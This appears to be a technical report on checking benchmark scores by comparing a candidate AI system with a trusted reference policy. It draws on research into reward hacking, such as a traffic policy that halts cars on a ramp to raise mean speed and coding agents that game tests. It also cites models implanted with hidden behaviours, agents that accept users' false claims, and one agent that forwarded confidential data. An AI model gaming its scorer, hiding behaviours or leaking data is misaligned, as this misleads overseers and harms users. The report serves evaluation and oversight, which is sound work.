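# Comparing a system with a trusted reference policy to find misleading benchmark scores

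## What the comparison does and what a flag means

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for measuring an AI system, together with a way to score what the system does. Comparing the system with a trusted reference policy is a way to check those scores. An evaluator runs the system and the reference policy, a second system whose behaviour people have already checked, on the same task. The evaluator then determines separately which system scored higher and which behaved better. If the system that behaved worse scored higher, something about the task needs a closer look.

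### Benchmarks, scorers and averages

Anthropic defines the parts of a benchmark on its engineering blog. A task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria. A trial is one attempt at a task, and a transcript is the complete record of that attempt. A grader (also called a "scorer" in this report) is the logic that scores some aspect of the performance. It may be a program that looks for the right answer in a text, a suite of tests that runs submitted code, or another AI model that works through a list of criteria.

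The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines a policy as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in each state of the world. For benchmarks, a looser definition is enough, in which a policy is anything that maps an input to an action or output. Language models, hand-written programs and people driving cars are all policies in this sense.

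People who compare AI systems mostly use averages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits one statistical model to results from many benchmarks. It uses a single average for the roughly 16,000 questions of MMLU, a widely used question-answering benchmark. The paper relies on averages partly because question-level results are unavailable for many benchmarks.

An average cannot show which answers a scorer marked incorrectly, or even whether it marked any incorrectly. If a scorer wrongly passes five answers in a hundred and wrongly fails five others, the average is exactly right even though ten marks are wrong.

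Mistakes that don't cancel are also hard to see. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) gives an example from a 41-question test of models from six laboratories. On one question, the automatic grader marked 12 of 36 attempts correct. All 12 came from three laboratories whose models had happened to include something the question did not ask for, and the other three laboratories scored zero. One question in 41 can change an average by at most 2.4 percentage points, and anyone reading only the totals would attribute the difference to ability.

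*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes the general case for publishing results question by question. It gives the example of MMLU-Pro, a benchmark built to be harder than MMLU, on which newer models still score markedly higher than older models did on MMLU. Total scores alone don't show whether the models improved, the questions became too easy for them, or the questions leaked into their training data. The comparison with a reference policy requires question-level results, but these only show where a system scored well, and judging whether it deserved those scores requires a second source of information.

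### Two policies and two gaps

The candidate is the system whose score is in doubt. The reference policy is one whose behaviour on these tasks people have checked and found acceptable, though it need not be the best possible. Both run on the same input, and the score gap is the candidate's score minus the reference policy's.

Someone then judges how well each policy behaved, without using the benchmark's scorer. This judgement is the behavioural measure, and the behavioural gap is the candidate's value minus the reference policy's. An input x is a reversal when its score gap Δs(x) and behavioural gap Δb(x) have opposite signs, that is, when Δs(x) × Δb(x) < 0.

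A clear early example comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which simulated traffic on a highway with an on-ramp. A standard model of human driving controlled most of the cars, and a trained policy controlled the merging cars. The policy observed the position and speed of its own cars and their neighbours, and set its cars' acceleration. The researchers wanted short commutes, but in training they rewarded the mean speed of all the cars, which sounds like nearly the same goal.

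Policies built on smaller neural networks learned to merge, which slowed the highway traffic a little. Larger ones learned to stop on the ramp instead of merging. Highway cars greatly outnumbered ramp cars and no longer had to brake for them, so mean speed rose. Mean commute time also rose, because the ramp cars were stuck.

These invented figures show the arithmetic. Twenty cars each have 10 km to drive, and one has to merge. With the smaller policy, all twenty average 50 km/h and take 12 minutes. With the larger policy, nineteen cars average 60 km/h and take 10 minutes, while the merging car stands on the ramp until the simulation ends after 110 minutes.

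| Invented figures | Mean speed (the score) | Mean commute (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger policy (candidate) | 57 km/h | 15 min |
| Smaller policy (reference) | 50 km/h | 12 min |

The score gap is 57 − 50 = +7 km/h in the candidate's favour. Since a shorter commute is better, the behavioural measure is the negative of the commute time, and the behavioural gap is −15 − (−12) = −3 minutes. The gaps have opposite signs, so this stretch of traffic is a reversal.

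The table also shows why the method needs a second policy. A speed of 57 km/h and a commute of 15 minutes do not conflict by themselves, because they are in different units and nobody knows in advance which speed should go with which commute. A conflict appears only when two drivers are compared, because the signs of their differences in speed and commute time can be compared despite the different units.

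Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) later measured the size of the effect in *Correlated Proxies*. On the merging task, they compared the policy trained on speed with one trained to imitate the human-driver model, using a true reward that falls as commutes lengthen. The policy trained on speed reached a median of −57.38 thousand over five training runs, compared with −2.28 thousand for the imitation policy. A policy trained directly on the true reward reached −0.93 thousand, so the imitation policy was good enough to serve as a reference, even though it had clear room for improvement.

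Speed was chosen as the target because higher speeds go with shorter commutes among ordinary drivers. That connection broke when training pushed the policy to stop on a ramp indefinitely, which human drivers hardly ever do.

Both teams compared policies on results averaged over simulated runs. Their experiments therefore show that a score and a goal can rank two policies in opposite orders, but do not test whether a rule applied to each input would flag the right ones.

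### The possible combinations

Skalse and colleagues formally define the reversal for whole policies. They call two reward functions "hackable" when the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that J₁(π) < J₁(π′) while J₂(π) > J₂(π′), where J₁ and J₂ are a policy's expected total reward under each function.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each equally valuable. Suppose the scorer counts only the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1, and a robot that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen scores 0 although it did twice as much. This is a reversal. If the scorer instead counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, it can't rank two robots in the wrong order. But a robot that cleans everything except the kitchen gets the same score as one that cleans the whole house. This is a score tie, which means equal scores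 for different behaviour.

The inequalities in the definition are strict, so ties do not count as conflicts. The definition is also symmetric in the two reward functions, so it cannot show which one is wrong.

Research on machine translation offers a more complete way to count agreements and disagreements. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compares automatic translation scores with expert ratings on pairs of translations, including pairs for the same source text. It counts the pairs that the two measures rank the same way, the pairs they rank in opposite ways, and the pairs tied in one measure or both. The same categories apply when comparing two policies on one input.

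| Score gap | Behavioural gap | Name | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sign as the behavioural gap | Same sign as the score gap | Agreement | No visible conflict, though both measurements may share a mistake |
| Candidate higher | Candidate worse | Reversal | The scorer may reward the wrong thing, as with the stopped car |
| Candidate lower | Candidate better | Reversal | The scorer may penalise a good solution that its designers did not foresee |
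| Zero | Not zero | Score tie | The scorer may be too coarse, or may ignore something that matters |
| Not zero | Zero | Behaviour tie | The scorer may respond to something irrelevant, or the behavioural measure may be too coarse |
| Zero | Zero | Tie in both | The input does not separate the two policies |

Ties can be common. In the English–German data that Deutsch and colleagues used, 53% of the pairs had equal expert ratings, mostly because neither translation contained an error. Scores from GPT-4 tied on 47% to 70% of pairs, depending on the languages. The two leading metrics that output finely graded decimals tied on 1.3% of pairs or fewer.

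The number of reversals an evaluator finds therefore depends partly on how fine the scoring scale is. A pass-or-fail scorer can produce a reversal only when one policy passes and the other fails. If both pass but one does the task badly, their scores tie, and an evaluator who discards ties will miss the problem. On a very fine scale, even tiny differences count as gaps, so the statistical rule for flagging must set a minimum gap.

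### What a flag is evidence of

A flag marks an input for review. It records that two measurements conflict, and the fault may lie in several places.

A scoring error is the most obvious explanation for a flag, and the score can be too high or too low. Anthropic describes an agent that "failed" an evaluation as written but had found a better solution for the user. A reference policy that solved the same task in the expected way would have scored higher with a worse solution.

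The behavioural measure can also be wrong. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for catching coding models that game their tests, kept some tests hidden from the models. A program written to game the visible tests should pass those and fail the hidden ones. But some correct programs also failed a hidden test because they were slow, as did some honest attempts that didn't handle an edge case. An evaluator who used the hidden tests as the behavioural measure would have flagged some of these programs even though they weren't gaming the tests.

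A bad reference policy cannot produce a reversal by itself. If the scorer and the behavioural measure both rank the two policies correctly, the gaps agree, however poorly the reference policy did. Its faults can cause a reversal only by distorting one of the measurements. The scorer might overlook a mistake the reference policy made and score it too high. Or the evaluator might have measured good behaviour as closeness to the reference policy, so that a candidate looks worse for avoiding the mistake.

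Verdicts can also change from run to run. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) reports that, with AI models as graders, up to one verdict in six flipped between identical runs. Repetition still explained almost none of the variation in scores, which came mostly from the tasks and the choice of grader. Such flips have little effect on an average over many tasks, but they are a much bigger problem for a method that draws conclusions from single inputs, because one flipped verdict can create or hide a reversal.

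The simulated environment can also have bugs. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents in an aeroplane game for surviving without shooting, and some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game kept running. Developers of AI systems already sort suspicious results by cause. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated judges that examined coding tasks no attempt had solved, to determine whether the task was hard, the requirements were incomplete, the environment was broken or the grading had failed.

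The comparison does not show whether the candidate meant to cheat. The policy that stopped the car was trained on a reward for mean speed, and stopping raised mean speed. Laidlaw and colleagues call this reward hacking because the policy, trained on a stand-in reward, earned less true reward than the human-like driver. Their definition does not depend on intent. A flag is weaker evidence of reward hacking than that shortfall in true reward, because it concerns one input and can result from an unlucky run.

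### A trusted policy and a trusted scorer

Pan and colleagues define a "trusted policy" as one that humans have verified as having acceptable, but not maximal, reward. They gave one to their detectors, which had to identify misbehaving policies. A trusted policy performs the task itself, such as driving the car or writing the code, so its behaviour can be compared with the candidate's.

A trusted scorer grades responses but doesn't write its own. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one AI model graded responses during training, and a panel of three stronger models from different developers graded the same responses again. A criterion counted as met only if all three agreed. The authors call the panel's verdict a "reference reward", which is easy to confuse with a reference policy. They treat it as a stronger reference but "not ground truth". In *Rubric Dropout*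 (2026), a stronger judge similarly regrades responses every 20 training steps to track how much the training judge overrates them.

Grading one response with both the benchmark's scorer and a trusted scorer can show that the benchmark's score was too high, provided both use the same scale. It cannot show what an acceptable policy would have done with that input, or what score it would have received. Running a trusted policy provides this information, but someone still has to judge which of the two performances was better. A trusted scorer can make that judgement, so an evaluator may well use both a trusted policy and a trusted scorer, with the scorer as the behavioural measure. The trusted scorer must then be independent enough of the benchmark's scorer not to repeat its mistakes.

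### The procedure in order

No published study appears to have tested the input-by-input rule from end to end. The evidence comes from work that uses some of the steps, mostly with coding agents and driving planners. In full, an evaluator would do the following:

1. Choose a reference policy and check that it behaves acceptably on this kind of task.
2. Choose a behavioural measure that does not depend on the benchmark's scorer.
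3. Decide, before seeing any results, how large the two gaps must be for a flag and what to do with ties.
4. Run the candidate and the reference policy on the same inputs under the same conditions, more than once if their behaviour varies.
5. Apply the benchmark's scorer to both and compute the score gap for each input.
6. Apply the behavioural measure to both, ideally without knowing the scores, and compute the behavioural gap.
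7. Flag the inputs on which the gaps point in opposite directions, and list score ties and behaviour ties separately.
8. Review the flagged inputs to find out where the fault lies, and correct the benchmark's score only where the scorer turns out to be wrong.

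## Choosing the reference policy

Many policies behave acceptably on a given kind of task, but some are much more useful as references than others. The scoring errors a comparison can expose depend on how good the reference policy is and how it approaches the task.

### When a scoring error produces a reversal

Suppose that scores and true quality share one scale, say 0 to 100 points. A policy's score on an input is then its true quality plus whatever error the scorer makes:

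score = true quality + scorer error

Subtracting the reference policy's equation from the candidate's gives

Δs = Δq + Δe

Δs is the score gap. Δq is the candidate's true quality minus the reference policy's, and Δe is the error in the candidate's score minus the error in the reference policy's. The behavioural gap is the evaluator's estimate of Δq. We assume for now that this estimate is right.

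The score gap and the quality gap then have opposite signs only if Δe has the opposite sign from Δq and a larger magnitude. If the signs are opposite but the magnitudes are equal, the scores tie. If the signs are opposite and Δe has the smaller magnitude, the score gap keeps the correct sign and the evaluator sees nothing unusual.

Suppose a scorer gives long answers 30 points they don't deserve. The candidate writes a long answer that deserves 50 points, so it scores 80. The table shows what happens with four different reference policies (all figures are invented).

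| Reference policy | True quality | Scorer error | Score | Score gap | Quality gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much better, short answer | 90 | 0 | 90 | −10 | −40 | Agreement |
| Slightly better, long answer | 55 | +30 | 85 | −5 | −5 | Agreement |
| Slightly better, short answer | 55 | 0 | 55 | +25 | −5 | Reversal |
| Much worse, short answer | 30 | 0 | 30 | +50 | +20 | Agreement |

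A reference policy is most revealing when it is close to the candidate in quality but uses a different method. The scorer makes the same error about the candidate in every row, but only one reference policy exposes it. When both policies write long answers, the scorer's errors cancel. When the reference policy is far better or far worse than the candidate, the difference in quality either outweighs the error or favors the same policy as the error does.

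It also matters whether the reference policy is better or worse than the candidate. The candidate's true quality is 50, so the 30 undeserved points reverse its ranking against an accurately scored reference policy only if that policy's true quality is between 50 and 80. If the scorer instead took 30 points off a valid but unusual answer, the candidate would score 20, and the ranking would reverse only if the reference policy's true quality were between 20 and 50. A slightly better reference policy therefore helps detect inflated scores and a slightly worse one helps detect scores that are too low, which is a reason to use both if the budget allows.

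Reversals are even rarer when the scorer and the behavioural measure both give only a pass or a fail. One wrong mark can turn a difference between the candidate and the reference policy into a tie, but a reversal requires two mistakes on the same input, a wrong pass for one and a wrong fail for the other.

Scorers sometimes make errors about one system and not another. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examines the results of two agents, Generalist and Tool-Calling, on τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. The benchmark's grader ran on the Tool-Calling agent's episodes but skipped many of the Generalist's because of how they ended. Replaying the Generalist's actions through the same grader raised that agent's accuracy on 41 tasks from 0.30 to 0.43, while the Tool-Calling agent's accuracy barely moved. The difference in scorer error was therefore about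 0.13, to the Generalist's disadvantage.

Each agent ran with several language models. The correction narrowed the Generalist's deficit with every model but reversed the agents' ranking with only one, Gemini 2.0 Flash. The samples for each model were small, so this reversal is weak evidence. The figures are also averages over tasks, not results for single inputs.

### People and accepted solutions

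Human behaviour is an obvious choice of reference, partly because people who design scorers usually have it in mind. Laidlaw (2025), in *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, describes the reference policy as representing the behaviour a designer had in mind when writing the reward, or the behaviour from which a reward was learned. A scorer is likely to make fewer errors on behaviour that its designer expected. People also tend to use different methods from an AI system, so the scorer's errors on their work are less likely to cancel its errors on the candidate's.

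Human experts are expensive, differ from one another, and are sometimes too skilled. Using an expert who is far better than the candidate creates the situation in the first row of the table, where even a 30-point error causes no reversal. A person may also know things that the candidate couldn't have known, in which case the gap in behaviour partly measures the difference in information. Recorded behaviour is cheaper than hiring experts, but a recording can't respond when events unfold differently, which is a problem for driving benchmarks that replay human drivers. A program can sometimes imitate people well enough. For example, the driver model in the highway simulation by Pan and colleagues simply goes as fast as it can and slows down when it gets too close to the car in front.

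Many coding benchmarks already contain a solution that the project's own developers accepted, such as a patch (a set of changes to the code) that fixed a reported bug. Using it as the reference takes no extra work to produce a solution, and someone with a stake in the project has reviewed it. However, benchmark designers often build the tests so that this solution passes, which gives it the highest possible score. A candidate that passes undeservedly can then only tie with it, and a reversal can occur only when a candidate fails with a better solution than the accepted one.

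An accepted solution is also only one way to do the work. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that a human patch can contain unrelated changes or reflect one of several acceptable designs. *Benchmark Factory* describes a related problem with a check on the scope of changes. Models that worked with more effort more often produced patches larger than the reference, and they lost points for it. The check rightly penalized unwarranted changes, but it also penalized useful work that the reference lacked.

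### Rule-based programs

A simple program that follows fixed rules takes little compute and gives repeatable results, and its designers can inspect every step. It isn't trained, so it can't learn to exploit quirks of the scorer, although its designers can still write rules that do. Its usefulness depends mainly on how many of the inputs it can handle.

Banks, for example, have to check the statistical models they use to grant loans. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) proposes running a fixed set of automatic tests first and crediting an AI agent only with the faults those tests did not report. The tests serve as a rule-based reference policy, although the paper does not use that term. Ahmadi Achachlouei tried them on six versions of an invented credit model that contained five planted faults.

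The tests detected three of the five faults. In one version, they detected that the credit model gave the wrong weight to customers who were using most of their available credit, which turned a refusal into an approval. They detected nothing in a version where one group of customers had 45 defaults against an expected 20, because no rule compared defaults within groups. The reference policy was not useful on that input, and an agent that noticed the problem would look better than the reference policy simply because the tests didn't cover it.

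Ahmadi Achachlouei then added the missing rule and repeated the comparison. A scripted policy that only copied the tests' findings now judged 5 of 6 versions correctly, up from 4, although the policy itself had not changed. Under the proposal, the tests therefore stay fixed during each round of a study and can be improved only between rounds. It makes sense to keep any reference policy fixed in the same way, since changing it partway through would make the gaps on earlier and later inputs incomparable.

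### Smaller and earlier models

A smaller model or an earlier version of the candidate can attempt the same tasks in the same format. Its quality will often be close to the candidate's, which suits the derivation. A less capable model is useful as a reference because it may not have learned the trick that inflates the candidate's score.

Pan and colleagues tested this idea in 2022 with small neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. They built nine flawed rewards in four simulations and trained networks of different sizes, the largest being a hundred to ten thousand times the size of the smallest, depending on the simulation. They then measured how each network scored on the true reward.

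| Simulation | Flaw in the reward | True reward fell in larger networks | Fell suddenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalises acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalises lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Rewards speed instead of short commutes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Penalises harm to health too little | No | No |
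| Epidemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
| Aeroplane game | Gives smooth movement too little weight | No | No |
| Aeroplane game | Penalises shooting | No | No |
| Blood glucose | Counts health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine rewards led to misalignment, meaning that the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly at a particular network size, when the policy changed its behaviour. In one case, cars stopped merging and waited on the ramp. A network just below that size would make a good reference policy, because it resembles the larger one in most respects but does the task differently. Pan and colleagues similarly picked a small or medium-sized network as their trusted policy, after the experiments had shown that such networks earned a reasonable true reward without exploiting the flaw.

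However, smaller networks did not always behave better. When the reward penalised shooting in the aeroplane game, larger networks flew more skilfully and earned more of the true reward. Two of the five failures also depend on which goal an evaluator chooses. The larger glucose controllers reduced patients' health risk but used more insulin, so they did worse only for a patient who cared most about cost. In the epidemic simulation, the larger policy imposed restrictions sooner and kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. It counted as a failure because early restrictions might be politically unpopular.

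Some evidence also supports using an earlier version as the reference. In the aeroplane game with too little weight on smooth movement, longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. Laidlaw and colleagues found a comparable decline in a language model. Their reference was the model after it had learned from example answers but before reinforcement learning against a learned reward. Its median true reward was 16.37, compared with 9.16 after reinforcement learning with nothing to keep it near its starting point. The "true" reward was the output of a larger, more robust reward model, so the result shows that two reward models disagreed and is weaker evidence of what people would have preferred.

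*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 language-model agent configurations small coding jobs, each with a correct solution and a shortcut that looked finished. In 12 runs, most configurations never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut, and the worst did so twice. They differed much more in how often they accepted a user's insistent false claim without pointing out that the project's documentation contradicted it. Four configurations, including Opus 5 and Kimi K3, never did this in six replies, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did it every time.

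Six replies are very few, and the configurations differed in developer, training and surrounding software as well as size. The results are a reason to test a proposed reference model directly before trusting it. *BAITBENCH* (2026) provides one such test, with 180 machine-learning tasks that contain optional shortcuts. The agent can see the test answers in its files but is told to use them only through the official evaluator.

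A weak model may also look well behaved because it can't do much. *ClawsBench* (2026) ran agents in simulated workplaces with email, chat and similar tools. In the basic set-up, violations of the safety rules were close to zero because most agents never found the tools, and they completed few tasks. GPT-5.4 in the Codex software did find ways to act, and it forwarded confidential data to outside clients. The difference came from how the agents were configured, and the study did not isolate model size. But an evaluator who picks a small model for its clean record likewise risks mistaking inability for good behaviour. A policy that never acts avoids wrong actions without showing much about how the task should be done.

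### Scripted policies with known flaws

The policies discussed so far have to be trustworthy, but an evaluator can also write one that is bad in a known way and see what score it gets. This policy takes the candidate's place in a comparison with a good policy, and the evaluator knows the correct result in advance. It can't serve as a reference policy on its own, because nobody finds its behaviour acceptable.

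Ahmadi Achachlouei's study of credit models did this with five scripts. One gave the ideal response to each version of the credit model. The "parrot" repeated the automatic tests' findings, and "escalate-all" also requested further investigation of everything. The "decoy flagger" reported harmless differences as defects. The "anchored" policy treated the developers' claims about the credit model as true.

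| Scripted policy | Versions judged correctly | Faults found | Faults found beyond the tests | Specific failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 6 of 6 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Parrot | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Adds nothing to the tests |
| Escalate-all | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Decoy flagger | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 false alarms on 14 harmless differences |
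| Anchored | 4 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorsed all 3 false claims |

The four flawed policies tie on the two simplest measures, although an evaluator would want to treat them very differently. Counting false alarms, unnecessary actions and false claims separately distinguishes them. The author wrote both the scripts and the rules for judging them, so the study tests whether a set of measurements can detect behaviour the author already knows. It did not evaluate any language-model agents.

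AI developers can also train models to be flawed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) released 56 language models with implanted hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, that the models do not disclose when asked. The researchers built them to test auditing methods, but models like these could show whether a behavioural measure detects a flaw less obvious than a scripted one.

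The easiest flawed policy to use is one that does nothing useful. If its true quality is zero, its whole score is scorer error, so there is no need to estimate its quality. Jarmak ran a null agent that repeated its instructions on every gradable task in a large benchmark of her own. The agent received credit from some checkers and full marks from one, because that checker searched for words that also appeared in the instructions. She reports no rates, so the audit shows that the defect occurs but not how common it is.

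A scorer that matches keywords can give a useless answer the same score as a good one. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an automatically written scorer that checked travel plans for any of 30 action verbs. It gave the sentence "the museum was closed" the same score as a detailed plan for a visit. Four simpler methods of generating scoring code produced scorers that counted matching words for 35% to 75% of the 20 agents tested, depending on the method.

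Constant answers can score even higher. In *Avalon-M1* (2026), agents had to write an interpreter for WebAssembly, a format for running programs in web browsers. A program that printed an error for every input scored 75% as much as the best honest solution, and 53 of 225 sessions ended with exactly that score. *Avalon-M1* recommends that designers check that every stub scores about zero. A stub is a program that always passes, always fails, prints nothing or gives one fixed answer.

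An agent that does nothing can score higher than a working one. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that an agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the correct outcome is to leave the airline's records as they were. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found the same weakness on a smaller scale in the retail tasks, where doing nothing satisfied 5 of 115.

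These tasks show a limit of null agents. When inaction is the correct outcome, the null agent's behaviour on that input isn't entirely bad, so its pass is not simply a scorer error. The task is at fault because it is meant to test whether an agent understands the ticket rules, but an agent can pass without reading them. Null agents also expose only scoring errors that reward what they do. A scorer that gives an empty answer zero may still overrate a long, plausible wrong one. Driving researchers use a more demanding version, a blind probe that tries to drive without information the task requires.

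### What a good average justifies

Laidlaw and colleagues offer a formal account of what makes a score a reasonable stand-in for a goal. They define it relative to a base policy, which plays the part of the reference policy. Write R for the true reward, P for the stand-in or "proxy" reward, and π₀ for the base policy. J(π₀, P) and J(π₀, R) are the base policy's average proxy and true rewards, and σ(P) and σ(R) are the standard deviations of the two rewards under that policy. P is a correlated proxy if

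E[ (P(s,a) − J(π₀, P)) / σ(P) × (R(s,a) − J(π₀, R)) / σ(R) ] = r, with r > 0

where E is the average over the situations s and actions a that arise when the base policy runs. The calculation takes each situation and action, measures how far each reward lies above or below its own average, and multiplies the two results. If the rewards tend to be high together and low together, the average product r is positive. For ordinary drivers, high speed and short commutes go together in this way.

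The base policy also sets the threshold for reward hacking. A policy π optimised for the proxy is reward hacking if its average true reward is below the base policy's, or J(π, R) < J(π₀, R). Policies trained only on the proxy fell below this threshold in all five environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested. In the epidemic simulation, the true reward was −12.26 for the base policy, −29.57 for the policy trained on the proxy, and −2.65 for one trained on the true reward.

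A theorem in the same paper connects the two definitions. Let G be the candidate's gain in proxy reward over the base policy, in standard deviations, and let χ² measure how much the situations and actions in the candidate's runs differ from those in the base policy's. The gain in true reward, again in standard deviations, is then at least

(1/r) × (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

With r = 0.9 and G = 1, a difference of χ² = 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.43. With χ² = 10, the bound is −0.42, so the candidate may have become worse while its score improved. The bound holds only if the base policy has some chance of doing everything the candidate does. The car that stopped on the ramp barely meets this condition or fails it.

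These results justify using a checked policy's average as a minimum standard and having more confidence in the scores of candidates that behave like that policy. They also explain why it is so useful for the reference policy to use a different method from the candidate. When the two behave alike, the candidate's score is more trustworthy and there is less for the comparison to reveal. As the candidate's behaviour moves further from the reference policy's, the guarantee weakens and Δe is more likely to be large.

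None of this carries over to a single input. The correlation is an average, so the proxy can still misjudge individual situations. If five situations have true values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and proxy values of 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4, the correlation is 0.9, yet the proxy ranks the last two in the wrong order. The threshold is also an average, so a reference policy that is better overall may be worse on a particular input, and the evaluator has to measure its behaviour there. The definition of reward hacking applies only to policies optimised for the proxy, so it may not cover a benchmark's candidate, which may never have trained on the benchmark's scorer.

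Even a positive average correlation between the true and proxy rewards is weak protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues found that the two remained positively correlated in most cases where reward hacking occurred. Jarmak suggests measuring the correlation repeatedly for coding agents. An evaluator would keep a fixed sample of tasks, have experts judge the results for each new release, and investigate if scores rise but agree less with the experts' judgments. Jarmak has built a related check into her evaluation software, but it has never run on live data.

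### A checklist for the choice

An evaluator who is considering a policy as a reference can check five things:

1. Someone has checked its behaviour on the quality in question. A glucose controller that is excellent for health may be poor on cost, so a general reputation for good behaviour is not enough.
2. It is independent of the scorer. A model trained against the benchmark's own scorer may have learned the same tricks as the candidate, and the errors would cancel. Jarmak makes a similar point about reference answers: an answer produced with the tool under test can't show that the tool is wrong.
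3. It is able to do the task. Zhu and colleagues recommend that benchmarks include an automatic solver, which shows that each task has a solution. A reference policy that has passed the same trial at least had a fair chance to behave well.
4. It covers the range of inputs. Where the reference policy lacks the necessary rules, information or skill, the evaluator should set those inputs aside or find a second reference policy for them, because agreement there means very little.
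5. Its results are repeatable. In *SWE-NFI* (2026), five runs of the same coding agent on the same tasks kept the software working in between 67.1% and 71.9% of cases. A fixed program needs one run per input if the environment is stable too, but a reference policy that varies this much needs several.

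## Measuring behaviour without the benchmark's scorer

After choosing a reference policy, the evaluator needs a way to measure behaviour that doesn't depend on the benchmark's scorer. The measure also needs to show which policy did better, not just that the two behaved differently.

### Independence and direction

If an evaluator used the benchmark's own score as the behavioural measure, the two gaps would be identical. Their product Δs(x) × Δb(x) would be a square, which is never negative, so the evaluator could never find a reversal. Reusing part of the benchmark's scoring method causes a milder version of this problem. For example, a second AI model that grades answers against the benchmark's list of criteria will overlook anything the list omits.

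*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves a related limit for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic checker marks a model's answers during training. If a monitor has only the prompts, the answers, the checker's marks and the updates to the model, the same record can fit two cases. Either the checker's marks are right, or the model has learned to exploit the checker's mistakes. A deterministic monitor makes the same decision in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. To tell them apart, it needs outside information about which answers are correct, such as an expert's reading or a new test.

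The flagging rule needs a behavioural gap whose sign shows which policy behaved better. Suppose an evaluator replaces the behavioural gap with a distance D(x), which is zero when two policies behave identically and positive otherwise. Then Δs(x) × D(x) is negative whenever the candidate behaves differently and scores lower, so the rule flags all of those inputs and never flags one where the candidate scored higher. Putting a minus sign in front of the distance treats every departure from the reference policy as bad, so the rule flags every higher score that comes with different behaviour. In both cases, the flags depend on the score gap and not on which policy behaved better.

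The main ways to measure behaviour differ in these respects and in cost.

| Measure | Cost | Shows which policy did better? | Independence from the scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between action distributions | Low if both policies reveal their action probabilities | No | Doesn't use the scorer, but depends heavily on the reference policy |
| Real outcomes | Low in a simulator, often high elsewhere | Yes, if the outcome reflects the goal | Good if the scorer uses different evidence and the candidate can't alter the measurement |
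| Newly generated tests | Moderate | Only when someone knows the correct result | Good if the tests don't repeat the benchmark's assumptions |
| Blinded human review | High | Yes | Good if reviewers don't see the scores or know which policy is which |

### Distance from a trusted policy

Polynomaly, which Pan and colleagues published in 2022, tests whether a detector can identify misbehaving policies by their distance from a trusted one. One author compared the average true rewards of policies of different sizes from the traffic and epidemic simulations, and labelled each policy acceptable, problematic or ambiguous. The researchers dropped the ambiguous ones. The detector received the trusted policy and one other policy, and had to predict the other policy's label without seeing the true reward.

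The detectors compare the probabilities that two policies assign to each action. Let P be the unknown policy's distribution over actions in some situation, Q the trusted policy's distribution in the same situation, and M = ½(P + Q) their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a finite set of actions, KL(P‖M) is the sum over actions a of P(a) × log(P(a)/M(a)), which grows as P puts more probability on actions that M considers unlikely. Comparing both policies with their average makes the result symmetric and keeps it finite even when one policy never takes an action that the other does.

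The detectors' other measure is the Hellinger distance, which Pan and colleagues define for a finite set of actions as

H(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ (√P(a) − √Q(a))²

Many textbooks take the square root of this quantity. Taking the root changes the values but not which of two distributions is further from a third. It can still change results based on distances averaged over many situations.

These measures don't account for how dangerous a difference in behaviour is. Suppose that, in some situation, a trusted driver accelerates or brakes with probability 0.5 each, a second driver accelerates with probability 0.9, and a third brakes with probability 0.9. The second and third drivers are equally far from the trusted driver, with a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.10 (using natural logarithms) and a Hellinger distance of about 0.11. But if there is a child in the road, the second driver is much more dangerous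 than the third.

To apply the measures, Pan and colleagues ran the unknown policy and queried the trusted policy along the way:

1. They ran the unknown policy 5 times in traffic or 32 times in the epidemic simulation.
2. At every tenth step in traffic, and at every step in the epidemic simulation, they recorded the unknown policy's action probabilities.
3. They gave the trusted policy the same situation and recorded its action probabilities, but didn't carry out its action.
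4. They calculated the distance between the two distributions.
5. They combined the distances into one anomaly score for the policy, using either the mean or the range (the largest distance minus the smallest).

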